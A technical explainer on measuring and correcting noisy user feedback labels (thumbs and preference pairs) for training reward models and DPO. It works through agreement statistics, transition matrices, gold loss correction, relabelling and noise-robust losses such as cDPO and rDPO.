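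With one user label and two expert labels per item, a developer has three agreement rates, which are only enough to estimate three error rates. Estimating how often mistakes overlap as well requires further assumptions or more data. One option is to have a more careful expert recheck a random sample of the items on which all three labels agree, to estimate how often they are all wrong.

Pairs in which neither response is better also distort the estimate. Suppose 20% of pairs are like this, and everyone chooses at random on them. On the rest, users are wrong 10% of the time and experts are never wrong. The three-judge formula then gives a user error rate of 14% instead of 10%. The developer should remove pairs that experts call ties before estimating the flip rate.

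### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement rate $A$ with $A_c$, the rate that chance would produce if both judges used each label as often as they do now but assigned it at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{A-A_c}{1-A_c}$$

Two logs of 100 responses can have the same agreement rate and very different kappas.

| | First log | Second log |
|---|---|---|
| User and expert both label it good | 40 | 80 |
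| Both label it bad | 40 | 0 |
| Only the user labels it good | 10 | 10 |
| Only the expert labels it good | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the second log, the user and the expert each label 90 responses good, so they would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 82%, of responses by chance. Despite the 80% agreement rate, they never identify the same bad response, so the user's labels are useless for finding bad responses.

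Kappa also depends on how the developer records the votes. In the Llama-2 battles, kappa between users and one student is about −0.07 if the developer records each vote as for or against GPT-4-Turbo. If the site places the models at random and the developer records whether the left or right answer won, chance agreement is 50% and the same votes give a kappa of 0.46. The first figure is lower because it excludes the agreement expected from users and the student both usually preferring the stronger model.

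When chance agreement is 50%, kappa equals $(1-2u)(1-2e)$. Because this combines the errors of users and experts, a developer shouldn't use $1-\kappa$ as the flip rate. But kappa between experts can help correct a comparison. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* uses it to adjust the measured accuracy of a medical test when both the test and the reference depend on experts' readings. Without the adjustment, the test looks worse than it is.

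A low flip rate doesn't guarantee informative labels either. According to the three-judge formula, a program that always voted for GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2 would have an error rate of about 7%, compared with 22% for users.

Covariances subtract the agreement expected by chance, so using them instead of agreement rates is one way to remove the advantage of always choosing the stronger model. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses covariances to estimate the accuracy of classifiers. In the Llama-2 battles, however, the covariance between users and one student is slightly negative, so a three-judge covariance calculation has no solution. The estimate of 22% therefore relies heavily on assuming that errors are uniform.

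### Estimates from the labels alone

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021, is one way to find wrong labels without collecting a second set of labels. The developer splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others. The developer then sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives that label on items that carry it. For example, if responses labelled good have an average predicted probability of 0.8 of being good, then a response labelled bad with a 0.85 probability of being good is probably mislabelled, and the method flags it.

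*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied Cleanlab, an open-source implementation of this method, to five public datasets.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
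| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues treat the flagged share as an estimate of the noise in each dataset, and their training method uses it to decide how much data to ignore. But a flag only means that the classifier predicted a different label, which can happen when the item is hard to predict. If the classifier could not predict the labels at all, about half of the items would pass the threshold for the opposite label, even if every label was correct. SHP's 48% is close to that, so it may reflect the classifier's poor predictions more than labelling errors.

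The researchers' task setup probably made HH-RLHF labels harder to predict. Their reward models score one response at a time, while HH-RLHF consists of about 161,000 pairs. The 321,600 items are about twice that number, which suggests that each pair was split into one response labelled good and one labelled bad. If both responses in a pair were good, the rejected one would still be labelled "bad". A classifier given only that response could reasonably predict "good", and Cleanlab would flag the label even though the annotator's preference was correct.

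Low figures can also mislead. If users consistently reward flattery, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to predict that flattering answers are good, so it will agree with the wrong labels and the method will not flag them. Confident learning is better at finding scattered mistakes than systematic ones. The 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF therefore means that its labels are predictable, but they could still be wrong.

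A different method gave a lower estimate for HH-RLHF. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) kept the pairs intact and trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score and averaged the result across the models. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, so the models favoured the rejected response on average despite being trained on the opposite label.

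The researchers then ranked the pairs by this average and trained new reward models on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the bottom two tenths did worse than chance on a validation set, and reversing those labels improved the models. Models trained on the next two tenths were right about half the time. Many pairs in that range are probably close calls rather than mistakes. In one example with an average near zero, a user asked for help with a running routine, and both responses asked what kind the user wanted.

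GPT-4's labels followed the same pattern. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest averages, 54.4% of pairs with averages near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages. These results support the ranking, although GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases.

By this ranking, about 20% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong and another 20% are ambiguous. The total is close to the 39% that Cleanlab flagged. The match may be a coincidence, since the two methods probably count different units, but we would expect it if Cleanlab flags ambiguous labels as well as wrong ones.

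Wang and colleagues also cite an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who labelled its data. If both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, each would be wrong about 25% of the time. If their errors were still independent but the researchers were wrong only 10% of the time, the crowdworkers' error rate would be about 34%. The agreement rate is therefore compatible with the estimate from the reward models but doesn't confirm it.

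Better training results after filtering don't prove that the removed labels were wrong. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted HH-RLHF pairs into robust, ambiguous and non-robust. A reward model trained only on the robust pairs led to a better chatbot than one trained on everything. Removing hard but correctly labelled pairs could have contributed to that improvement.

### Careless users and closely matched models

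Cai and Li, who infer a user's attentiveness from votes between a stronger and a weaker model, define it as the probability $\eta_j$ that user $j$ judges carefully instead of tossing a coin. The user then prefers the stronger model's response with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\,(\mu-\tfrac{1}{2})$$

where $\mu$ is the probability that a careful person would prefer it, averaged over prompts. Half of the coin tosses go against the careful choice, so the user's flip rate is $(1-\eta_j)/2$.

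The votes alone do not determine this rate. Suppose a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time. The user could be fully attentive while the models are nearly equal, with $\eta=1$ and $\mu=0.6$. Or the stronger model could always be better while the user pays attention to only one pair in five, with $\eta=0.2$ and $\mu=1$. The flip rate is zero in the first case and 40% in the second, and we could not distinguish the two cases by collecting more votes.

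Measuring $\mu$ separately with expert labels can settle this. Cai and Li suggest using a few tens of pairs, but that works reasonably well only if one model is much stronger. For example, suppose experts prefer the stronger model's response in 27 of 30 pairs, while users choose it 66% of the time across a large log. With $\mu$ at 0.9, average attentiveness is 0.4 and the flip rate is 30%. But the 95% interval for $\mu$ runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, so the flip rate could be from 17% to 33%.

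Expert errors make users look more attentive than they are. If the experts in this example were wrong 10% of the time at random, the true $\mu$ would be 1.0 rather than 0.9, and the users' flip rate would be 34%.

Cai and Li identify careless users with an algorithm that alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. They tested it on 400 simulated users with about 50 votes each, with a reward model supplying the careful choices. They then trained a chatbot using DPO, both with and without votes from the least attentive fifth of users. The table shows how often the trained chatbot beat its starting model.

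| Careful preference for the stronger model ($\mu$) | All users | After filtering | Filtering by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the models were equally good, filtering didn't help because attentive and careless users both chose each model half the time. The simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work with real people.

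Real users also ask about different subjects, which can make careful users look inattentive. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts per topic. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. If careful users have preferences similar to GPT-4-Turbo's, one who asks only about films will choose GPT-4 about 53% of the time. With a single $\mu$ of 0.75 for everyone, that user's estimated attentiveness would be 0.13. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by topic and estimating $\mu$ for each group, but each group then needs its own expert labels.

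The model also assumes that users make errors at random. If the stronger chatbot writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one without reading either will appear highly attentive.

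## Modelling uneven errors and correcting the labels

Users can be much more likely to upvote a bad response than to downvote a good one, or the reverse. A single flip rate treats these errors as equally likely. Suppose experts judge 600 rated responses in the fitting part of the expert set and call 360 good and 240 bad.

| Expert label | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 306 (85%) | 54 (15%) | 360 |
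| Bad | 96 (40%) | 144 (60%) | 240 |
| Total | 402 | 198 | 600 |

Users and experts agree on 450 responses, or 75%. Users recognise most of the good responses, but they upvote two in five of the bad ones. A uniform error rate of 25% would be too high for the good responses and too low for the bad ones.

### Counting errors in each direction

The percentages in the table form a transition matrix. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an item with target label $i$ has observed label $j$:

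$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0.15 \\ 0.40 & 0.60 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows represent good and bad responses, the columns represent thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and each row sums to one. Let $q_g$ be the chance that users downvote a good response, here 0.15, and $q_b$ the chance that they upvote a bad one, here 0.40.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, give the counting rule, which divides the number of items with target label $i$ and observed label $j$ by the number with target label $i$. They cannot apply it directly because they have no true labels. A developer with an expert set can use the expert labels as a good substitute, although errors in them distort the matrix. If the experts in the example were wrong on a random 10% of items, the users' true upvote rates would be about 89% for good responses and 31% for bad ones. The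 rest of the example assumes the experts are right.

If the developer oversampled upvoted or downvoted responses, the counts need weighting, as in any other stratified sample. Without weights, an expert-labelled set of 300 upvoted and 300 downvoted responses would give estimated upvote rates of 74% for good responses and 25% for bad ones, instead of 85% and 40%.

The matrix gives the chance of a thumb given the quality of the response, but the developer sees the thumb and wants to know the quality. Bayes' rule turns one into the other, using the 60% of responses that are good:

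$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{up}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.85}{0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.40} = 0.76$$

The same calculation for a downvoted response gives 0.27. These two numbers depend on the share of responses that are good, so they can go out of date even if users judge as accurately as before. If a new version of the chatbot gave good responses 80% of the time, an upvoted response would have an 89% chance of being good and a downvoted one a 50% chance.

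The developer could detect such a change without new expert labels. If a share $s$ of all ratings are thumbs-up, the share of good responses is $(s-q_b)/(1-q_g-q_b)$. With 67% thumbs-up this gives 60%, and with 76% it gives 80%. But the formula is correct only if the matrix has stayed the same. A better chatbot may make subtler mistakes, which users upvote more often. A rise in thumbs-up would then partly reflect errors that users no longer notice.

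### From thumbs to preference pairs

A developer can turn thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes into preference pairs by matching an upvoted response with a downvoted one and labelling the upvoted one as better. If the qualities of the two responses are independent, multiplying their Bayes probabilities gives the share of pairs with each combination of qualities.

| | Downvoted response is good | Downvoted response is bad |
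|---|---|---|
| Upvoted response is good | 21% (tied) | 55% (correct) |
| Upvoted response is bad | 6.5% (reversed) | 17% (tied) |

About 55% of the pairs are in the right order, 6.5% are reversed and 38% are tied because both responses are labelled good or both are labelled bad. Among the untied pairs, the flip rate is $6.5/(6.5+55.4)$, or about 10.5%. This is far below the 25% error rate on single responses because a single mistake usually produces a tie, and a reversal requires a mistake on each response.

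The flip rate depends only on the matrix:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{q_g\,q_b}{q_g\,q_b + (1-q_g)(1-q_b)} = \frac{0.06}{0.06+0.51} \approx 0.105$$

This is useful because the two responses in a training pair normally answer the same prompt, so their quality is not independent. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and get good responses 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and get them 30% of the time. The share of tied pairs rises from 38% to 58%, since both responses to an easy prompt are often good and both to a hard one are often bad. The flip rate among untied pairs is still 10.5%.

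The flip rate changes if the mistakes within a pair are connected. A user who likes long answers may upvote a long bad answer and downvote a short good one for the same reason. In the worst case, every time a user downvotes the good response in a pair, they also upvote the bad one. The flip rate is then 20%, about twice the estimate. Experts can check for this connection by judging a sample of actual pairs.

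A developer who sets the flip rate in a training loss to 10.5% accounts only for the 62% of pairs that aren't tied. In the tied pairs, one response is labelled better even though the two are equally good. These labels mostly cancel out, but only if users choose at random between equally good responses. If each tie counts as half a win for either side, the label for the upvoted response should be about 0.74, compared with 0.89 if all the pairs were untied.

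### Why the log alone cannot reveal the matrix

Many different matrices can explain the same user labels, so those labels alone are not enough to estimate the matrix, though using only them would be cheaper. Suppose that users upvote one kind of response 85% of the time and another kind 40% of the time. Perhaps the first kind is always good and the second always bad, and users upvote 85% of good responses and 40% of bad ones. Or perhaps users never make mistakes, and the two kinds are good 85% and 40% of the time. Or users might upvote 95% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, with the first kind good 87% of the time and the second 27%. Collecting more user labels would measure the two upvote rates more precisely but would not help choose between these explanations.

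*Dual T* (2020) describes the general problem that a transition matrix can be split into the product of two matrices, so part of the supposed noise can instead be attributed to the quality of the items. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) addresses this by choosing the explanation in which the true classes are as distinct as possible. In the example, that means assuming the first kind of response is always good and the second always bad. The method finds a unique answer if some items are clear prototypes of each class.

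Such prototypes, called anchor points, are items that almost certainly belong to one class, so the labels they receive directly reveal that class's row of the matrix. If a developer knows that a response is good, the chance that users upvote it estimates $1-q_g$. In two-class tasks, an algorithm can look for anchor points by finding the items with the highest predicted chance of each observed label.

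Anchor points work only if users are equally likely to misjudge every response in a class. In chatbot feedback, the surest examples of bad responses are also the easiest for users to recognise. For example, users might upvote only 5% of responses whose code crashes immediately, but 40% of bad responses overall. A matrix based on the crashing code would make user labels look much more accurate than they are.

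Several labels per item can replace anchor points. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) discusses an earlier result that at least three informative labels per item are needed. This resembles the three-judge formula for one user and two experts. Product logs usually have one label per item, so some methods borrow the labels of the two most similar items, assuming that all three belong to the same class. This assumption is risky for text, because a correct and an incorrect answer can differ by only one digit.

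In *Beyond Images*, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022) tested two methods based on a classifier's confident predictions and one based on similar items. Earlier work on images had reported errors of about 0.05 in such methods' estimates of the matrix. In the tests on text and tables, the error was usually around 0.1 or more. With two classes, an error of 0.1 means the two rows are off by ten percentage points on average. At the tests' noise level of about 30%, guessing 50% for every entry would give an error of only 0.2.

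An error of 0.1 in the estimated upvote rates can greatly change the estimated flip rate for pairs. If the true upvote rates are 85% and 40% but a method estimates 75% and 50%, the estimated flip rate is 25% instead of 10.5%. If it estimates 95% and 30%, the estimated flip rate is 2%. Pan and colleagues, who applied Cleanlab to public preference datasets, describe matrix estimation as brittle in reward modelling. A few hundred expert labels are therefore far more useful here than another million thumbs ratings.

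### Gold loss correction

Sometimes the trusted items have expert labels but no user labels. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called gold loss correction, which estimates the matrix from such items. The developer first trains a classifier on the user labels to predict how likely users are to upvote a response, then runs it on the trusted items. Its average prediction over the items experts labelled good estimates the first row of the matrix, and its average over those they labelled bad estimates the second.

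The developer then trains a new model to predict quality. For each item with only a user label, the developer uses the matrix to convert the model's output into a predicted chance of an upvote, and the loss compares that prediction with the user label. If the model gives a response a 90% chance of being good, the predicted chance of an upvote is $0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.40$, or 80.5%. For trusted items, the loss compares the model's output directly with the expert label. The model can therefore learn that a response is good even though users sometimes downvote responses like it.

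When the expert set consists of rated responses, as in the example, counting the actual thumbs is simpler and safer. The averaging method assumes that, once a response's text is known, knowing its true quality would not improve the prediction of the thumb. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this reasonable because people who give noisy labels usually don't know the true label. But a chatbot user often has other evidence, such as whether the code ran. A classifier that can't distinguish working code from broken code would predict similar upvote rates for both. In the extreme case, it would predict 67% for every response, making both rows of the matrix identical.

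The averages must also use the classifier's probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues tried using the most likely label instead and found that the resulting matrix was highly biased. In the example, taking the most likely label from a perfect classifier would give an upvote for every good response and a downvote for every bad one, so users would appear to make no mistakes.

The researchers tested the method by corrupting labels on purpose. In one test, they used about 7,800 single-sentence film reviews, each positive or negative, and treated 5% of the labels, about 390, as trusted. They repeated the test at eleven levels of corruption and averaged the error rates.

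| Type of corruption | Trusted labels only | All labels, no correction | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced with a random label | 45.4% | 27.5% | 24.2% |
| Reversed | 45.4% | 50.2% | 24.9% |

The large gain in the second row comes mostly from tests where more than half of the labels were wrong. An uncorrected model then learns the opposite of the truth, and developers can detect this only with trusted labels. Random replacement makes at most about half of the labels wrong, which is closer to ordinary user feedback. The gain in those tests was about three points. The correction takes little effort, but a developer with 75% agreement should not expect a large improvement from it.

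A more accurate matrix might not help much either. On a 100-class image dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced their estimate with the true matrix and lowered the average error by only about one percentage point. Adjusting the estimate to match the overall frequency of each label made no difference. But they generated the noise from a single matrix, so these tests do not show what happens when errors vary within a class.

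### Changing the labels before training

A developer can also correct the labels without changing the training method. The simplest option is to use soft labels, which replace each thumbs-up with 0.76 and each thumbs-down with 0.27, the probabilities from Bayes' rule. These are the right estimates when only the user's rating is known. They prevent a model from becoming certain about a response just because one user liked it.

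However, the soft labels have a weakness as training labels. A model trained on many similar responses learns their average label. Suppose it can recognise a kind of response that is always good. Users upvote these responses 85% of the time, so their average soft label is $0.85 \times 0.76 + 0.15 \times 0.27$, or 0.69. For a kind that is always bad, the average is 0.47.

| Training labels for thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Average for responses that are always good | Average for responses that are always bad |
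|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: 1 and 0 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Soft: 0.76 and 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Inverted: 1.33 and −0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Soft labels therefore bring the two kinds closer together than the original thumbs did. The order stays right, so soft labels may do little harm to a model that only ranks responses. But a developer shouldn't read the trained model's score of 0.69 as a 69% chance that the response is good.

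The last row uses a formula from *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group that tested Cleanlab. It sets the label to $(r-q_b)/(1-q_g-q_b)$, where $r$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The resulting labels are no longer probabilities, but they average out to the true labels. They have more random variation, because each wrong thumb counts for more. The formula also fails when $q_g+q_b$ is close to 1, because the denominator is then near zero. This happens when users upvote good and bad responses about equally often.

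Relabelling replaces a doubtful label with its opposite. In the example, the matrix alone doesn't justify this, since an upvoted response is probably good and a downvoted one is probably bad. If 90% of responses were good, a downvoted one would have a 69% chance of being good. Flipping every label that is probably wrong would then mark all downvoted responses as good, leaving no examples labelled bad to learn from. Useful relabelling requires evidence about the particular response, such as an expert's verdict, a failed test or a strong disagreement with a reward model.

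A model that supplies this evidence can also reinforce its own mistakes. Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*, point out that wrongly corrected labels often stay in the data for the rest of training, and the model learns them as correct. Their method keeps re-estimating the matrix as the labels change, so that training also allows for errors in the corrected labels. Nguyen and colleagues wait until the training loss has settled, then blend the model's predictions with the original labels instead of replacing those labels. On image and text classification datasets, this removed about 25% of the label errors on average. If it worked equally well on the thumbs in the example, the error rate would fall from 25% to about 19%.

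Dropping doubtful items is more cautious than reversing them. If a method flags 100 labels and 60 of them are wrong, reversing all 100 leaves 40 wrong labels, while dropping them leaves none but discards 40 correct ones. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared the two approaches on four public preference datasets, using five ways of identifying suspect pairs. They trained a chatbot with DPO on each version of the data and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Dropping gave a higher average score than reversing in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

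Dropping pairs whose labels conflicted with a majority of six reward models gave the best results. It beat training on the original data for all four datasets, while reversing those labels did so for only one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, training on the original data scored 6.3, dropping the pairs raised the score to 8.5, and reversing their labels lowered it to 3.2.

But some of these differences may come from chance variation in training. Dropping only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that all six reward models disputed gave a score of 3.3, far worse than dropping more pairs or dropping none, and there is no obvious reason why the most cautious cleaning would do the most damage. The study supports dropping disputed pairs over reversing them when a model makes the judgement, but it provides little evidence about labels that an expert has checked.

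Dropping suspect items fails when they are difficult rather than mislabelled, because the model then learns mainly from easy cases. In *Learning Robust Recommenders from Noisy Implicit Feedback via GMM-Weighted Bayesian Transition Matrix*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also object that discarding noisy items wastes data.

Reweighting keeps every item but gives less influence to those with unreliable labels. One possible weight is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the chance that the label is right. A label that is certain to be right gets a weight of 1, and one that is right half the time gets 0. In the example, thumbs-up would get 0.52 and thumbs-down 0.45, so the balance between them would barely change. Weights make more difference when some topics have much better labels than others. They can't fix a bias that consistently favours bad answers, because a small weight only makes the model learn the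 bias more slowly.

### When errors depend on the topic

A single matrix assumes that users are equally likely to misjudge every good response, and likewise every bad one. Suppose the totals are the same as before, but 400 of the 600 responses answer general questions and 200 answer health questions, where users often reward reassurance.

| | General questions | Health questions | All 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
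| Good responses that users upvoted | 247 of 260 (95%) | 59 of 100 (59%) | 85% |
| Bad responses that users upvoted | 28 of 140 (20%) | 68 of 100 (68%) | 40% |
| Agreement with experts | 90% | 46% | 75% |
| Chance that an upvoted response is good | 90% | 46% | 76% |
| Chance that a downvoted response is good | 10% | 56% | 27% |
| Flip rate among untied pairs | 1.3% | 60% | 10.5% |

The combined matrix describes neither topic well. The thumbs are good enough to use almost unchanged on general questions, but they seem to be worse than useless on health questions. A pooled soft label of 0.76 would present an upvoted health answer as probably good when it is slightly more likely to be bad than good.

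With separate matrices, the developer can treat the topics differently. Users upvoted bad health answers more often than good ones by 9 percentage points, but the margin of error was about 13, so these votes may carry no information about quality. The evidence is too weak to justify reversing the health labels. It would be safer to drop the votes and ask experts to label more health answers.

Finer divisions would widen the margin further, and topic may not be the right way to divide the data. If the problem is reassurance, it will affect relationship advice too, and a separate matrix for each topic could miss the pattern.

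A developer can train a correction model on the expert set to predict the expert's label from the user's thumb, the topic, the length of the response, whether it is a refusal, and perhaps a reward model's score. The model's prediction becomes a soft label for each item in the log. With only a few hundred expert labels, the model has to be simple, such as a logistic regression with a handful of features. It can account for thumbs being less informative on health questions without a separate estimate for every combination of features.

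This approach has its own risks. The model can't account for errors that depend on features it wasn't given. It may also learn to ignore the thumb and predict the expert's opinion from the text, which would discard what users know about their own requests. Comparing the model with a version without the thumb as an input shows whether user feedback still contributes anything.

CleanRM extends this approach by estimating both error rates for every item. A network predicts the two rates, and the method uses them to correct each user label as described above. It then matches corrected items to trusted ones with similar text and adjusts the network to bring their labels closer together. Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets. They kept 5% of the labels clean and added errors to the rest, with the chance of an error depending on a reward model's prediction for the item. The table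 shows how much of the variation in clean test labels each trained model explained ($R^2$). A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average label every time.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Gold loss correction | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all items | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
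| CleanRM with separate rates for each item | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

A single matrix helped on every dataset, but item-specific rates helped more. The comparison favours CleanRM because the researchers generated exactly the kind of noise it models. The version with one error rate also used the same rate for good and bad responses, so ignoring differences between items does not fully explain its poor results. Gold loss correction is the fairer comparison for a developer who has measured the error rates for both good and bad responses.

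The method also needs more trusted labels than the example provides. If the datasets are about as large as in the group's earlier study, 5% is roughly 1,400 labels for HelpSteer and several thousand for the others. According to a theorem in the paper, the estimated rates approach the true ones if each neighbourhood of similar items contains trusted examples of both good and bad responses. An expert set of 600 can't cover every kind of conversation that densely.

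### How 572 corrections changed a reward model

The topic in the example covers a third of the responses, but errors in a much smaller group can also change a model. *WildReward* built its training data by using gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to judge how satisfied WildChat users were from their next messages, which produced about 186,000 labelled responses. The researchers noticed that some users complained when the chatbot had correctly refused a harmful request, which made the refusal look like a bad response.

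The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to classify whether each response that had drawn a complaint was a refusal and, if so, whether the request was harmful. They corrected the labels of about 572 justified refusals, or 0.3% of the dataset. No human expert reviewed each case.

They then trained a reward model with and without this step and tested both versions on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs. Its two safety subsets cover sensitive prompts, where the refusal is the better response, and harmless prompts, where the helpful answer is better. The researchers also tested a separate step called feedback mining, which relabels some neutral messages as positive if the same user praised a similar exchange within two turns.

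| Training data | Sensitive prompts | Harmless prompts | Chat | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 90.4% | 72.0% | 79.3% | 75.6% |
| Without the refusal correction | 28.5% | 97.0% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Without feedback mining | 68.3% | 77.5% | 77.3% | 73.6% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% | 77.0% | 74.5% |

The refusal correction raised accuracy on sensitive prompts from 28.5% to 90.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model without the correction had learned to choose harmful answers over refusals. But accuracy on harmless prompts, where the correct choice was a helpful answer over an unnecessary refusal, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The correction apparently made the model more likely to choose refusals in general, not just justified ones.

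Whether this is an improvement depends on the product. With equal numbers of sensitive and harmless prompts, the correction raises average accuracy from 63% to 81%. If only 2% of prompts are sensitive and the benchmark rates apply, the model makes about 44 mistakes per 1,000 pairs without the correction and 276 with it. Some mistakes are more serious than others, so the developer can't judge the correction by the number of mistakes alone. A chatbot trained with the corrected reward model might still become irritatingly cautious.

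The correction was also one-sided because the review covered only responses that had drawn complaints. It could correct the label on a good refusal, but not on a harmful answer that a user had praised. The review also added no new examples of helpful answers to requests that merely sound dangerous. Such examples might have taught the model when a refusal is unnecessary.

It is unclear whether the version without the correction left out the 572 responses or restored their original labels. The researchers say that they excluded the corresponding data, but they also attribute this version's poor result to negative labels on valid refusals. The experiment measured the effect of adding good examples of refusals if they left the responses out, or the effect of correcting errors if they restored the original labels. Feedback mining, which has nothing to do with refusals, also changed accuracy on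 sensitive prompts by 11 to 22 points, so the size of the effect may not be stable.

Even so, changing 0.3% of the data had a very large effect on one kind of decision and almost none on chat or maths. An average noise rate hides errors concentrated in this way. Correcting all 572 labels would lower the overall error rate by about 0.3 percentage points, far less than the margin of error for an expert set of 600. A random sample of 600 would contain about two of these refusals. The researchers checked 100 random items from their dataset and saw little noise, but a check that small would usually miss errors this rare.

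A developer therefore needs to look for such groups deliberately. The expert set should have a separate stratum for refusals, with justified and unnecessary ones judged separately, and should include harmful answers that users upvoted. Users of Meta's chatbot also withheld hearts from justified refusals, so the problem isn't limited to WildChat or to written complaints.

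## Training losses for a known, uniform flip rate

A developer who has estimated the flip rate ε can build it into the training loss instead of changing the labels. The three main ways to do this can produce quite different models with the same ε. All three modify the ordinary preference loss, so they work for both reward models and DPO.

Let $z$ be the model's margin for the observed winner, the response that the user label marks as better. The ordinary loss is $L = -\log\sigma(z)$, and the loss with the label reversed is $L' = -\log\sigma(-z)$. The examples below assume uniform noise with ε = 0.105, the flip rate among untied pairs in the thumbs example.

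### Three formulas

Like gold loss correction, forward correction adjusts the model's prediction before comparing it with the label. A response can become the observed winner in two ways. Either the target judgement favoured it and the label stayed as it was, or the target judgement favoured the other response and the label flipped. Adding the two probabilities gives the loss

$$L_{\text{forward}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-z)\big]$$

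The model's own probability, $\sigma(z)$, still describes the target judgement.

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, mixes in a little of the reversed loss:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon L'$$

This is label smoothing, here training on a label of 0.895 instead of 1. Chowdhury and colleagues credit cDPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper. They show that the cDPO loss is never lower than the forward loss, so minimising the cDPO loss keeps the forward loss down too. But the two losses reach their minimum at different margins.

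Robust DPO, or rDPO, is Chowdhury and colleagues' own proposal. It subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it, then rescales the result:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The subtraction makes the loss unbiased, which means that its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. To see why, suppose the correct label favours response A, and let $L$ and $L'$ now be the losses for labels favouring A and B. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is correct and the formula applies as written. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label is reversed, so $L$ and $L'$ change places. The average is

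$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon L'\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L'-\varepsilon L\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big]L}{1-2\varepsilon} = L$$

The $L'$ terms cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$.

### What each loss learns from the same votes

Suppose that, before any flips, 80% of target judgements on some kind of pair favour A and 20% favour B. After the flips, the share of user labels that favour A is $0.895 \times 0.8 + 0.105 \times 0.2$, or 73.7%. With plenty of data, the model learns a different probability that A is better under each loss.

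| Loss | Learned probability | Margin for A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.737 | 1.03 |
| cDPO | 0.687 | 0.79 |
| rDPO | 0.800 | 1.39 |
| Forward correction | 0.800 | 1.39 |

Plain DPO learns the share in the user labels, 0.737. Forward correction learns 0.8, the probability that would produce 0.737 after flips at a rate of 0.105. rDPO also learns 0.8, since $(0.737-0.105)/(1-0.21)=0.8$.

cDPO ends up further from the target than plain DPO. The flips have already pulled the labels towards an even split, and smoothing has the same effect as flipping another 10.5% of them: $0.895 \times 0.737 + 0.105 \times 0.263 = 0.687$. It makes the model more cautious but doesn't undo the noise.

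cDPO has the same weakness as soft labels for single responses, because the flips are already in the average that the model learns. Its label of 0.895 is still sensible for one pair seen alone. If the target always favours one response, and we have no other evidence about which, the observed winner is the right one 89.5% of the time.

As long as ε is correct and below one half, all four losses preserve the order by training the model to give A a probability above 0.5 whenever most target judgements favour A. On a tied pair, where users choose at random, all four train the model to predict 0.5.

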